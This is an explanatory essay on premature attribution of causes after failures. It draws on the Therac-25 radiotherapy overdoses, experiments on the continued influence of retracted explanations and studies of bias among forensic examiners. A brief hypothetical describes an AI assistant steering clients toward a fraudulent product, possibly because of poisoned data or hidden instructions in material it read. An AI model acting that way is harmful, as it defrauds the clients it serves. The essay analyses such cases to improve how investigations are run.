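# Premature attribution in investigations of AI system failures

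## What is premature attribution?

Premature attribution is naming a cause or a responsible party more firmly than the evidence at the time allows. It can follow any accident or failure, including that of an artificial intelligence (AI) system. A police officer at a crash scene may say the driver was at fault, or a company may announce within hours that a customer misused its product, before anyone has examined the records. Such a claim may be wrong, and it may also influence what investigators later find, though that influence is much harder to establish.

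### The Therac-25 overdoses

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a corporation owned by the Canadian government. Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven of them. Between June 1985 and January 1987 the machines gave massive overdoses to six known patients. Leveson points out in *Medical Devices* that no official body ever investigated the accidents. Leveson and Turner pieced together the fullest account, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), from lawsuits and the files of regulators in both countries.

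The Therac-25 could treat a patient with electrons or with X-rays. A rotating turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each, and three microswitches signalled the turntable's position to the computer. If the turntable was in the wrong place, a patient could receive a dangerously concentrated beam. AECL's previous model had independent hardware circuits to prevent this, but on the Therac-25 the company relied mostly on software.

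On 26 July 1985, at a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine shut down five seconds into a treatment and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed the key to proceed, which was routine, and kept pressing it after each pause until the machine locked after the fifth. A technician from AECL, the manufacturer, later estimated the dose at 13,000 to 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 for a typical single treatment.

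AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault. They suspected that a microswitch had failed briefly, so they wired up the error conditions they assumed had occurred. This exposed weaknesses in how the machine sensed the turntable's position, which they fixed. The company then told hospitals that its analysis showed "an improvement over the old system by at least five orders of magnitude", a hundred-thousandfold gain in safety. Yet in its final incident report to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), AECL wrote that it "cannot be firm on the exact cause". Its quality assurance manager later testified that the tests on the switch were inconclusive.

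In December 1985, a woman treated on a modified machine in Yakima, Washington, developed red stripes across her hip. Leveson and Turner report that the staff took the injury seriously, considering a reaction to chemotherapy and X-raying her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. The staff also wrote to AECL, whose support supervisor replied in February 1986 that neither a malfunction nor an operator's error could have caused the damage, and that there had apparently been no similar cases. The hospital's conclusion was "cause unknown".

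A month later, in Tyler, Texas, a patient received an overdose that killed him within five months. AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day, could not reproduce the error, and suggested an electrical problem. One of them reportedly said that the machine could not overdose anyone. An outside engineering firm found no electrical fault, the hospital resumed treatment on 7 April, and on 11 April the machine fatally injured a second patient. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could reproduce the error at will. It occurred when she corrected a prescription quickly, because the software missed the change and left the machine with mismatched settings.

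The sixth overdose, again at Yakima, in January 1987, came from a different bug. A routine that ran hundreds of times during set-up added one to a counter on each pass. The counter could only go up to 255, so it rolled over to zero on every 256th pass, and when it was zero the program skipped its check of the turntable. An operator who pressed "set" at that instant could fire the beam with the turntable out of place. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads where his doctors had prescribed 86.

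Whether AECL's claim was premature does not depend on whether the microswitch was to blame at Hamilton. The microswitch theory is probably wrong, but no one has strictly refuted it. Ed Miller of the FDA thought that the second Yakima fault had "probably occurred" at Hamilton too. Leveson and Turner also consider software the likelier explanation, but they add that nobody can now determine which error, if any, was responsible.

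### Cause, contributing factor and blame

An attribution is premature if it is firmer than the evidence available when it is made, even if it later proves correct. AECL described its evidence fairly when it told the FDA that it could only suspect a cause, but it wrote to hospitals as if it had found the fault, giving them a figure for the gain in safety. A denial can also be premature. In its letter to Yakima, AECL ruled out the machine when it had no explanation for the Hamilton accident that it could support.

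Causes, contributing factors and blame are distinct, though people often use the words interchangeably. The standard definitions of the first two come from *Annex 13* (2024), the accident investigation rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency. Causes are the actions, omissions, events or conditions that led to an accident. Contributing factors are those whose absence would have made the accident less likely or its consequences milder. Neither term implies fault. Blame is the judgement about who should answer for what happened. It is outside the scope of the investigation, whose sole objective under the rules is to prevent further accidents.

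The Tyler overdoses illustrate all three. The bug in the editing routine was a cause. The lack of independent hardware protection was a contributing factor, and the evidence for this is unusually good. The older Therac-20 had the same bug, but when students at the University of Chicago kept making odd corrections at the console, the only result was blown fuses. The lawsuits dealt with blame. Leveson and Turner consider "human error" a nearly uninformative finding, since someone designed, maintained or operated every part that failed, and they think "software error" is not much better.

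Pilots doubt that a disclaimer about fault has much effect. In IFALPA's *Removal of “Causes” in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023), the international federation of pilots' associations argues that a paragraph headed "causes" is often the only part of a long report that the media read, and that the public takes it as a list of culprits. The federation wants investigators to write "contributing factors" instead, and notes that authorities in Australia, Brazil, New Zealand and several other countries already avoid the word "cause". The federation has an interest here, since such paragraphs often embarrass pilots, but its description of how readers behave is plausible. However, dropping "cause" would make it harder to distinguish factors that played different roles, such as the bug and the missing interlock at Tyler.

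A first statement here means the earliest account of cause or fault from someone with authority, whether in public or inside an organisation. After an AI failure, it could come from several sources. The company that built or deployed the system usually investigates first. Police get involved if someone is injured or a crime may have occurred. Safety boards examine transport accidents, regulators examine breaches of the rules they enforce, and courts decide liability. Journalists often publish before any of the others have finished.

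These parties do not see the same evidence. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) describe a hypothetical financial firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can read its own logs and prompts. The company that supplied the model can inspect its parameters and training data. An outside regulator may have only the inputs and outputs, and must report with less confidence. The parties best placed to identify a cause early are therefore often those that stand to lose by naming it. This is one reason *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) urges governments to require companies to keep and share the key data.

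### Why investigators still need a hypothesis

Investigators can still start with a hypothesis. MacLean (2010), in *Investigating Industrial Investigators*, quotes manuals for workplace accident investigators that say "early hypotheses are necessary to guide evidence collection", and cites research in which working hypotheses made people more accurate at diagnosis. A switch that reports the turntable's position was a sensible place for AECL's engineers to start, and investigating it uncovered real defects.

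*The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses*, by the American geologist Chamberlin (1890), is the classic account of how a sensible guess can mislead an investigator. It describes how a premature explanation becomes a tentative theory, then an adopted one, then a "ruling theory" that directs what the investigator looks for and how he interprets it. Earlier reformers had tried to prevent this by banning theory and collecting only facts, but Chamberlin thought the result lifeless. He valued hypotheses because they suggest where to look, and he recommended working with several at once so that an investigator wouldn't grow attached to any one of them or attribute an event with several causes to only one.

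Chamberlin also saw that calling a theory provisional is not much protection. A person can hold a view tentatively for a long time, feel careful and fair for doing so, and never examine the other explanations. In a first statement, "we currently believe" is better than "we have determined", but the wording matters less than whether anyone is still testing the alternatives.

### How a first statement could change a later finding

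The first statement about the cause of a failure can influence a later finding by affecting what evidence people collect, how they read ambiguous evidence, and what witnesses and colleagues tell them. It can also make it harder for an institution to reverse itself.

Evidence collection comes first, and mistakes there are the hardest to undo. When problems with the Therac-25 began, Leveson and Turner write, investigators assumed that the hardware was at fault and examined only the hardware. In AI systems, much of the best evidence is short-lived. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that the text assembled for a model when it acts, and the model's internal state at that moment, are rarely saved. In their hypothetical case, the cause could be poisoned training data, a corrupted entry in the document store that the assistant consults, hidden instructions in something it read, a model update, or a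 weak check on the assistant's power to make transactions. If the firm's chief executive announces on the first morning that hackers planted instructions, engineers will save the prompts but may not think to copy the document store before it changes.

Much of the evidence in an investigation fits more than one explanation. Leveson and Turner observe that a software error on a machine like the Therac-25 can always be mistaken for a momentary hardware failure unless the system records its internal state, which the Therac-25 did not do. Evidence about AI failures can be ambiguous too. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) mentions a study in which corrupted data in a shared memory was mistaken for misalignment, a defect in the model's own aims. Someone who already has a cause in mind can overlook the other explanations. In a mock workplace investigation, MacLean told participants beforehand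 that a worker or a piece of equipment had a poor safety record, and this biased the conclusions of both students and professional investigators. Unlike a minister's guess, though, a poor safety record is some evidence of the cause.

Witnesses and colleagues hear first statements too. If a witness has heard the official explanation before giving an account, the agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it seems, and the investigator may be unable to tell that this has happened. In criminal justice, Kassin and colleagues (2025) recommend shielding both lay witnesses and forensic examiners from a suspect's confession, so that their judgements stay independent of it. The Therac-25 hospitals had a related problem. AECL told Yakima, and then Tyler, that it knew of no other overdoses, although it had at least been told about Hamilton. Each hospital was left to investigate its own injury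 as an isolated case, with no reason to call the others.

The last route involves the institution that made the statement. By early 1986 AECL had promised its customers a hundred-thousandfold improvement and assured one of them in writing that an overdose was impossible. It also faced a lawsuit from the patient burned in the first accident, in Georgia. Admitting a software fault would have meant retracting both assurances while that suit was pending. Leveson and Turner say that companies commonly withhold the details of engineering mistakes for fear of liability and lost business. But they had no access to AECL's internal deliberations, so the claim that such fears slowed the company down is inferred from motive. The Therac-25 offers less direct evidence for this route than for the others.

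### A wrong statement and an influential one

A count of overturned first statements is a poor measure of the harm that first statements do. An overturned statement shows that somebody made an error, but it does not show anchoring, the influence of an initial explanation on later judgements. If anything, the reversal suggests that investigators eventually escaped that influence. A confirmed statement is just as hard to interpret, because it may have been right all along or may have biased the inquiry towards confirming it, and an outside observer cannot tell which.

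Showing that the statement had an influence requires a comparison with people who judged the same evidence but never heard the statement. Experiments on retracted explanations can provide this comparison, but real inquiries, such as those into automated-driving crashes, seldom can. Without it, there must be a record that the inquiry changed course after the statement came out, such as a dropped lead or a cancelled test, preferably with a note of the reason.

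The Therac-25 case has no comparison group, but it does have one record of this kind, a report on the first Yakima overdose that the hospital's physicist wrote after the second. He quoted AECL's letter about the five orders of magnitude and explained that, with such an improvement, "we did not believe that there could have been any accelerator malfunction". This record is close to ideal because it identifies the claim, the people who relied on it and the conclusion they drew. But the physicist was recalling events from a year earlier, and he had a reason to explain why his hospital had missed an overdose. The claim was also not the only influence, since Leveson and Turner point out that the staff lacked the means to investigate the machine further and believed that no other hospital had seen such an injury.

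AECL's own engineers concentrated on hardware after Hamilton, but the case that the microswitch announcement kept them focused on it is weaker. The company's safety analysis of March 1983 had already excluded software errors, two years before anyone was hurt. Longstanding confidence in the software could have led to both the announcement and the narrow search, without either causing the other.

Other people heard AECL's explanations but did not rely on them alone. Within two months of the Hamilton accident, a consultant working for the clinic recommended a device to verify the turntable's position independently of the computer. AECL did not install one until 1987. Gordon Symonds, of Canada's radiation protection bureau, accepted that the microswitch was flawed but also criticised the software. At Tyler, Hager had heard both that an overdose was impossible and that the trouble was probably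 electrical. He still found the bug within two days of the second accident, helped by an operator who remembered exactly which keys she had pressed.

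## Does a first explanation keep its hold after it is corrected?

The staff at Yakima relied on AECL's assurance, which the company had not withdrawn. If it had, they might have looked at the machine afresh, or the assurance might have kept influencing their judgement. Psychologists have studied the second possibility since the 1970s. They often find that people keep using a retracted explanation in their reasoning even when they remember the retraction. This is called the continued influence effect. Psychologists disagree about how large the effect is and whether relying on a retracted explanation is always a mistake.

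### A number and a cause

The best-known evidence that a starting point can influence later judgements comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They asked people what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. Participants first watched a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at either 10 or 65, and judged whether the true percentage was higher or lower than that number. They then moved up or down from the number to reach their own estimate. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the 10 and 45% among those who saw the 65, according to a University College Dublin summary (UCD, 2019). Paying people for accuracy did not reduce this anchoring effect.

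An official's early statement about a failure differs from the number in the wheel experiment. The statement usually carries some information about the cause, so giving it weight is reasonable, whereas the wheel had nothing to do with Africa. People can also use the statement to interpret other evidence, which they can't do with a number on a wheel. An engineer who has heard that a customer misused the product can use that idea to explain an odd log entry or a missing record, and each item then looks like support for it. Finally, no one in the wheel experiment took the number back, so the result is no basis for predicting what happens when an official withdraws a claim.

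### The warehouse fire

Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert of the University of Michigan ran the experiments that gave the effect its name and reported them in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994). Two earlier conference papers give shorter accounts of some of the experiments. Johnson and Seifert borrowed their method from Wilkes and Leatherbarrow, who in 1988 asked people to read a series of bulletins about a fire at a stationery warehouse.

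In the basic version, each participant read thirteen short messages, one to a page, without turning back. The fourth message reported a fire captain's view that a short circuit in a closet had started the fire. In the fifth, a police investigator named Lucas relayed reports that the closet had contained cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. Nobody stated that these had fed the fire, but it was clearly implied. Later messages described thick, oily smoke, intense heat, explosions, and toxic fumes that put two firefighters in hospital. Near the end, Lucas sent a second message saying the closet had been empty. The story therefore resembles a case in which an official explains what caused something and later withdraws the explanation.

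Participants then wrote down what they remembered, spent ten minutes on an unrelated task and filled in a questionnaire. Ten questions were about facts in the messages, and another ten required inferences, such as what could have caused the explosions or why an insurer might refuse to pay. A coder who did not know which version each person had read counted the answers that fitted the idea of carelessly stored paint and gas. The last questions checked whether the participant had noticed a correction.

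Johnson and Seifert (1992), in *Memory and Discredited Information*, used this method to test whether a faster correction works better. They divided 64 students into three groups. One read the correction as the twelfth message, and another read it as the sixth, immediately after the false report. A control group learned from the start that the closet was empty. The control group averaged 1.3 answers that fitted the paint-and-gas story, compared with 3.5 in the late-correction group and 4.0 in the immediate-correction group. More than 90% of each corrected group recalled the correction.

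The result for the immediate correction is more surprising, because those readers learned that the closet was empty before they read about any smoke or explosions. When Lucas withdrew the report, they had read almost nothing that the paint and gas could explain. They apparently went back to the withdrawn claim later, when they had something to explain.

The next experiments in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (Johnson and Seifert, 1993) examined why. One group of students read that a shop across the street sold oil paint and gas cylinders, and that the warehouse closet was empty. Most of them remembered the shop's stock when asked, but they gave an average of only 1.13 answers that fitted the paint-and-gas story. Students who read that the materials were in the closet averaged 3.88 if they saw no correction and 3.40 if they did. The higher counts therefore depended on the materials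 being somewhere they could have contributed to the fire, and not merely on students having paint and gas in mind.

Another result from the same experiment makes the effect look less alarming. When the researchers asked directly what caused the fire, only 13% of all participants named the paint and gas, even though one of the three groups had read that the materials were in the closet and had never seen a correction. The others suggested faulty wiring or arson, or left the answer blank. The withdrawn claim appeared mainly in answers about the smoke, the explosions and the insurance. An investigator could likewise drop the official explanation from the conclusion and still rely on it when interpreting individual pieces of evidence.

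In a further experiment with 81 students, Johnson and Seifert compared a denial alone with a denial followed by another possible cause. After the correction, some participants learned that firefighters had found petrol-soaked rags and suspicious empty drums in the storage hall. The table gives the average number of responses per person.

| What participants read | Answers fitting paint and gas | Answers fitting arson | Direct mentions of paint or gas |
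|---|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas in the closet, no correction | 4.32 | 1.47 | 3.47 |
| Paint and gas, then "the closet was empty" | 4.14 | 1.33 | 3.71 |
| Paint and gas, then "empty", then signs of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 | 3.25 |
| Empty closet from the start, signs of arson | 2.10 | 4.33 | 0.29 |

The denial alone made almost no difference. When people were also told about the signs of arson, they reasoned about the fire much as if they had never heard of the paint, although they still mentioned it far more often than the group that had never heard of it.

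Later versions of the experiment have found smaller or less regular effects. *I know It’s false, but I keep thinking as if it were* (Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek, 2023) repeated the comparison between corrected and never-misinformed readers with 44 French speakers, who divided points among possible answers. The corrected group gave an average of 21.7 points out of 60 to answers involving the false claim, and the control group gave 15.8. Relative to the spread among individuals, the difference was 0.69 standard deviations, less than half the 1.52 in the original experiment. Because the sample was small, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.3.

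Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, tested online whether offering an alternative cause works better than a bare denial. The results were inconclusive when people wrote their own answers, but the evidence moderately favoured the alternative when they divided points among set answers. An alternative cause probably does help, but less dependably than the table suggests.

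### Why a denial may not be enough

One explanation of the effect is that a denial removes a cause without replacing it. As people learn about an event, they build a mental model whose parts support one another. Without the paint and gas, the explosions and oily smoke have no cause, and people prefer a complete but wrong account to a correct but incomplete one. On this view, suggesting arson makes the correction work because it gives people another cause for the fire.

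The other explanation is a failure of retrieval. The claim and its correction both stay in memory, but a question about explosions brings gas cylinders to mind more readily than Lucas's second message. Swire-Thompson (2022) cites an experiment by Wahlheim and colleagues in which people believed misinformation less when they remembered the correction, as this account predicts. *Suppression of Misinformation in Memory* (Johnson and Seifert, 1994) reports an experiment that measured the interference directly. Students read, for example, that an athlete would sign for Boston, and later that he had signed for Dallas. A third of a second after a sentence about his "new team", they were slower to recognise the word "Dallas" than readers whose story had mentioned Boston only in passing. The delay disappeared with a longer pause. The slowing was reliable across readers but not across stories, so the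 evidence is modest.

Connor Desai and Reimers tried to separate the two accounts by adding a group that never read the original claim. These people read about the paint and gas only in the correction, where they learned that a closet "reportedly containing" such materials had been empty. They had no chance to build a model of the fire around the paint, yet they mentioned it about as often as people who had first been misled. The researchers concluded that the effect might come from recalling the paint without its context. Laurent and colleagues disagree. They argue that if the two groups match, the correction may have worked completely, and people might have made the remaining mentions anyway. This fits the 1992 experiment, in which students who had never heard of paint in the closet still averaged one reference to such materials.

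The two accounts are compatible, and both can explain why an alternative cause helps, since it fills the gap and gives people something else to recall. A company that corrects its first statement by saying only "the customer was not at fault" leaves the failure unexplained, and adding "our update on Tuesday disabled a check" would explain it. But an investigator may have no alternative to offer yet, and naming one just to make the correction more effective would be another premature attribution. A list of the causes still under examination might fill part of the gap, but Johnson and Seifert tested only a single, vivid alternative.

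### How large is the effect?

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, found that misinformation keeps some influence after correction, but their estimates of how much differ widely. *Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) combined 52 samples with 6,878 participants and estimated the persistence at 0.75 to 1.06 standardised units, which is large by the standards of psychology. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found an average correlation of 0.05, barely distinguishable from zero. That is equivalent to about 0.1 standardised units, around a tenth of the earlier estimate. These estimates are too far apart to reliably predict how much influence would survive a particular correction.

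Chan and colleagues found that misinformation persisted more after correction when people had thought of reasons to support it. An engineer does this when a manager asks how the customer could have caused the failure. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked better when they came from the source of the original claim. They worked less well when that source was credible, when people had heard the claim repeatedly, or when time had passed before the correction. An official statement that the news repeats for a week before correcting it would meet all three of these last conditions. Johnson and Seifert's result for immediate correction may not conflict with the finding about time, because their "late" correction came only a few pages after the false report.

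Researchers have not settled how well corrections work in general. In December 2025, Chan and Albarracin (2025), in *Reply to*, defended their meta-analysis of attempts to correct misinformation about science against a critique by Butler and colleagues. How much a retracted claim continues to influence people may also depend on whether it concerns an event or a person. *Did he or didn’t he?* (Mickelberg, Walker, Ecker and colleagues, 2025) describes mixed evidence that retracted accusations continue to affect impressions of the accused. One possible reason for the difference is that a false cause fits the other facts of an event, while an accusation is often unconnected to what else people know about the accused. In an investigation, a claim about the cause tends to be an accusation too. "The driver was speeding" both explains the crash and accuses the driver, so its influence after a retraction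 may be closer to that of a false cause than to that of an accusation alone.

### When continued reliance is reasonable

Connor Desai, Madsen and Pilditch (2020) argue in *The rational continued influence of misinformation* that it can be rational to keep relying on an explanation after it is retracted. A retraction also comes from a fallible source, so people who have heard two conflicting statements need not accept the later one in full.

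For example, suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that speeding caused a crash. A police officer then blames speeding, and the reader thinks officers are four times as likely to do so when speeding was the cause as when it wasn't. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, the odds rise fourfold from 3:7 to 12:7, or a probability of 63%. Someone else then denies that speeding was the cause. If the denial is independent and just as trustworthy, it divides the odds by four, and the reader is back at 30%. If the second speaker is only one and a half times as likely to deny it when the denial is true as when it is false, the odds fall to 8:7, and the reader should still think speeding 53% likely, well above the original 30%.

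Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch (2019), in *Source reliability and the continued influence effect of misinformation*, tested a model of how retractions affect belief on 101 people. Participants read short news reports, including one in which a police officer blamed a road accident on the driver. Either the officer or a different source later retracted the claim. Participants also estimated how reliable each source was and how often it would make mistakes. The researchers put the average estimates into the model, which assumed that whoever issues a retraction already knows about the first statement. The model predicted that after the retraction, belief in the cause would stay above its original level and trust in the sources would fall.

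The results only partly fitted the model. People who had read the retracted claim agreed more with statements based on it than people who had never seen it, and they lost trust in the sources. But when asked directly how probable the cause was, they lowered their estimates further than the model predicted. This resembles the warehouse fire, where few people blamed the paint when asked outright. Connor Desai and colleagues add that many participants accepted the assumptions that make it rational to keep relying on the retracted claim, but very few could do the full calculation. A group's average can therefore match a rational model even if hardly anyone in the group reasons that way.

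Researchers can vary the credibility of the sources to test whether people keep relying on a retracted claim because they distrust the retraction or because their memory or reasoning lapses. If people are weighing testimony, they should rely more on the claim when the person retracting it is less credible than the person who made it. Schaper and Bayen (2025), in *Relative source credibility affects the continued influence effect*, found that relative credibility does matter, and they interpret this as evidence of rationality. Yet considerable reliance can remain even after retractions that readers rate as highly credible, which distrust does not explain well. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang (2010), in *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation*, report that the effect occurs even when people remember the retraction well, but this does not rule out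 distrust, because people can remember a retraction without believing it.

The warehouse story gives readers some reason to doubt the correction. Burning paint and gas cylinders would produce oily smoke, explosions and toxic fumes, while envelopes and pencils would not. Someone who learns that the closet was empty might reasonably wonder whether Lucas was right the first time. The petrol-soaked rags remove much of that doubt because they offer another explanation for the same facts. The benefit of offering an alternative cause therefore doesn't prove that people cling to a false model, since it would also appear if they were weighing the evidence sensibly.

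The remedy depends on why people keep relying on the first explanation. If they believe the retraction but fail to apply it, a timely reminder could help. If they doubt the retraction, they need to see the evidence behind it. Their doubt is sometimes justified. When a company admits a software fault and then withdraws the admission without giving a reason, investigators would be right to keep examining the software.

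### Readers and investigators

Most participants in these experiments were students or online volunteers who read short, invented stories and had nothing at stake in their answers. Madsen and colleagues tried out eight stories and kept the four that produced the largest effects. This is sensible for studying how the effect works, but it may make the effect look more common than it is.

The effect may be weaker or stronger outside the laboratory. It may be weaker because investigators often work in teams, while experimental participants usually work alone, and *The inhibitory impact of collaboration on the continued influence effect of misinformation* (2024) reports that collaboration reduces the effect. It may be stronger because Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to unring the bell*, found that corrections changed beliefs much less when the misinformation came from real life (a correlation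 of 0.14) than when researchers had made it up (0.48). Professional investigators should be tested separately, since their training might protect them.

The largest difference is that none of these readers could collect evidence. Someone investigating a real fire who suspected paint could search the ashes for cans, and finding none might dispel the suspicion more thoroughly than any message from Lucas. But the same suspicion could also keep the investigator searching the closet while someone else clears away the rags before anyone examines them.

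## Are trained investigators and forensic experts affected?

Experiments show that what trained investigators hear beforehand can change both what evidence they collect and how they interpret it. This happens even though, unlike the readers of the warehouse story, they have experience and can look for evidence themselves. The effect tends to be stronger when the evidence is ambiguous, but its size varies too much between experiments to give a general figure.

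### What investigators collect

Woodcock, Drury and colleagues (2005) noted in *Using simulated investigations for accident investigation studies* that earlier research on biased investigations bore little resemblance to the real task, in which investigators must decide what information to gather as well as interpret it. Some later experiments resemble the real task more closely.

One study tested a situation similar to an official naming a cause too early. Van den Eeden, de Poot and van Koppen (2019), in *The forensic confirmation bias*, had 58 crime scene investigators and 36 students examine an ambiguous mock crime scene. Beforehand, some participants received information pointing to suicide, some received information pointing to a violent death, and the rest received none. They then described their impression of the scene and listed the traces they wanted to secure. The information affected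 their first impressions and the number of traces they listed, and those who expected a murder listed the most. Stewart and Kukucka (2025) report in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* that the information had an equivalent effect on the investigators and the students.

Collecting more evidence at a suspected murder is partly good sense. But if police announce that a murder was a suicide, investigators may collect fewer of the traces that could prove the announcement wrong.

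Nina Sunde and Itiel Dror ran a comparable test on digital forensic examiners in 2021. Fifty-three examiners from eight countries analysed the same file of emails, chats and documents from a work computer, according to Forensic Magazine's *Study Suggests Digital Forensic Experts are Prone to Bias*. All of them knew that someone had leaked confidential information, and a control group knew nothing else. Some of the others also heard that the suspect had confessed, and some that she had sided with the workers in a wage dispute. The rest heard that the police thought someone had framed her, according to Scottish Legal News' *Study reveals worrying biases of forensics experts*. Sunde and Dror counted how many of eleven selected traces each examiner noticed.

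Examiners who thought the suspect might be innocent found the fewest traces, and those who had heard about the wage dispute found the most. Those who had heard about the confession found almost the same number as the control group. A confession points to guilt more strongly than a wage dispute does, so these results don't fit a simple theory in which firmer claims produce more bias. Perhaps examiners who believed the case was already solved saw less reason to keep searching, but the experiment did not test that.

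Examiners who received the same information also disagreed widely with each other. No examiner found all eleven traces, although the traces were not complex, and about a quarter found four or fewer. The most consistent group scored 0.51 on a scale of agreement where researchers regard anything below 0.667 as inadequate. An organisation that gives its logs to a single examiner may therefore miss important evidence even if nobody has suggested a cause.

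In both experiments, someone else supplied the theory. Barbara O'Brien's 2009 experiments with a mock police file tested what happens when people commit to a theory themselves. Participants who named a suspect early in the file then sought and interpreted evidence in ways that supported their choice, more than participants who had not yet named anyone. They were not professional detectives, but their position resembles that of a company that announces a cause and then investigates it. An outside investigator who hears the announcement has made no such commitment and may find it easier to consider other causes.

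The closest evidence on industrial accidents comes from a mock workplace investigation by MacLean, Brimacombe and Lindsay (2013), in which a poor safety record biased both students and professionals. The study also found a general tendency to blame the worker. The professionals made more sophisticated decisions than the students about what to investigate, so training seems to have improved their work without making them immune to bias.

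### How examiners read the same evidence

Fingerprint examiners compare a mark from a crime scene, often partial or smudged, with a clean print from a known person. *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (Dror, Charlton and Péron, 2006) describes a test of five examiners who had an average of 17 years' experience and did not know when the test would take place. A colleague showed each examiner a pair of prints and said it was the pair that the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid train bombing case. The pair was actually one that the same examiner had declared a match in a real case about five years earlier. The examiners were told to ignore the background and judge only the prints. Three now said that the prints did not match, one said there was too little information to decide, and only one repeated the original decision.

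The researchers anticipated objections to their small sample. They argued that if they had tested fifty experts instead of five, and none of the additional experts had changed their minds, about 10% would still have proved vulnerable (the exact figure is four in fifty, or 8%). But examiners sometimes change their minds for no apparent reason, and the experiment had no control condition to measure how often this happens.

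A follow-up by Dror and Charlton, also from 2006, did have one. It is the source of the widely quoted figure, repeated by Stewart and Kukucka, that examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgements after hearing of a confession or an alibi. *An Industrial Revolution for Fingerprint Science?* (Charlton, 2011) gives the full results. Six experts each re-examined eight pairs of prints from their old cases. They received no background for four pairs. For the other four, they received everyday case information that contradicted their earlier decision, such as that the suspect had confessed or had been in police custody at the time of the crime. The table groups the 48 decisions by the experts' original decision.

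| Original decision | Information this time | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Match | None | 1 of 12 |
| Match | Suggested the suspect was innocent | 4 of 12 |
| No match | None | 1 of 12 |
| No match | Suggested the suspect was guilty | 0 of 12 |

The 17% comes from four changes among the 24 decisions made with background information. The experts also changed two of the 24 decisions made without it, or 8%, the same rate that Dror and colleagues had offered as a worst case for their first experiment. If the six changes had fallen at random across the 48 decisions, four or more would have been among those with background information about a third of the time. No expert who heard that a suspect was guilty changed an exclusion to a match. The follow-up is therefore weak evidence on its own, and it shows examiners abandoning a match rather than wrongly declaring one, which is the error that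 can put innocent people in prison.

The first experiment is more convincing, despite having only five participants, because four of them changed their conclusions. That is far more than the background rate of changes in the follow-up could explain. The experts believed that the FBI had publicly admitted the match was wrong. This context was extreme, so the experiment is a poor guide to routine casework, but a reasonable guide to cases where a powerful institution has already announced the answer.

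The number of possibilities an examiner considers may also matter. A set of National Academies slides describes a 1987 experiment by Larry Miller in which fourteen examiners compared hairs from a crime scene with hairs from suspects. Miller chose suspects' hairs that looked broadly similar to the crime scene hair, but none came from the same person. Examiners wrongly declared a match in 30.4% of their answers when they received a hair from one suspect, and in 3.8% when they received hairs from five. When the first statement about a failure names one cause, the investigator is in a position similar to that of an examiner given one suspect's hair.

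Software can bias examiners, as a talkative colleague can. Fingerprint databases return a list of prints ranked by similarity to the mark from the scene. Stewart and Kukucka describe an experiment in which researchers shuffled these lists before examiners saw them. The examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and declared it a match more often, whether or not it was one.

Stewart and Kukucka tested whether face-recognition searches have a similar weakness. The software compares an image of an unknown person with a database and returns possible matches, and a person then decides. The researchers had 149 members of the public compare a real surveillance image of a suspect with three similar-looking people, all presumably innocent. Participants did this twice. In one task, each candidate came with a confidence score of 98, 90 or 84, which participants thought the software had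 calculated. In the other, each came with a biographical detail: he had committed similar crimes, he had been in prison when this crime took place, or he had served in the military. The researchers assigned the scores and biographical details at random.

A higher score made a candidate look more like the suspect, with average ratings of 4.21, 3.58 and 3.20 on a seven-point scale. But the score had no effect on whom people picked, and each candidate received about a third of the identifications. The biographies had a small overall effect on the ratings, just short of statistical significance, but 51% of those who picked someone chose the man with the criminal record, compared with 26% for the prisoner and 23% for the veteran.

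One task used white faces and the other used black faces, so the experiment can't establish whether a story biases people more than a number. Inattention is also a problem, since only 21 participants made fewer than two mistakes on six simple statements about what they had seen. Some may have noticed that a man had been in prison but missed that this gave him an alibi. The participants' lack of training matters less than it seems because, according to a report cited by Stewart and Kukucka, only 5% of the FBI agents who used such software had completed formal training.

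### How broad is the evidence?

The effect extends beyond fingerprints and faces. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (Curley, Breese and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 review by Cooper and Meterko, which found 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines in which confirmation bias had an influence. Even DNA analysis has been vulnerable. In an experiment that Stewart and Kukucka mention, analysts reached different opinions about a mixed sample depending on whether they knew that one suspect had accepted a plea bargain.

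A count of studies shows how widely an effect occurs, but not how large it is or how often it changes a conclusion. There are also null results, such as work by Schiffer and Champod, cited by Charlton, in which information about the case did not change how many features people marked on a print before comparing it with another. Charlton's own experiment with 20 examiners found that they marked fewer features when a suspect's matching print was alongside. Contextual information can evidently affect one stage of an examination without affecting another.

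Difficulty probably explains some of this variation. Five of the six changed decisions in the fingerprint follow-up involved pairs that independent experts had rated difficult. Stewart and Kukucka cite similar findings that context had more effect on distorted or incomplete bite marks and on inconclusive polygraph charts. Researchers often choose ambiguous material because clear material leaves little room for an effect, so bias changes answers more often in their experiments than it would in ordinary casework. Disputed failures differ from ordinary casework, however, because their records are less likely to point clearly to one cause.

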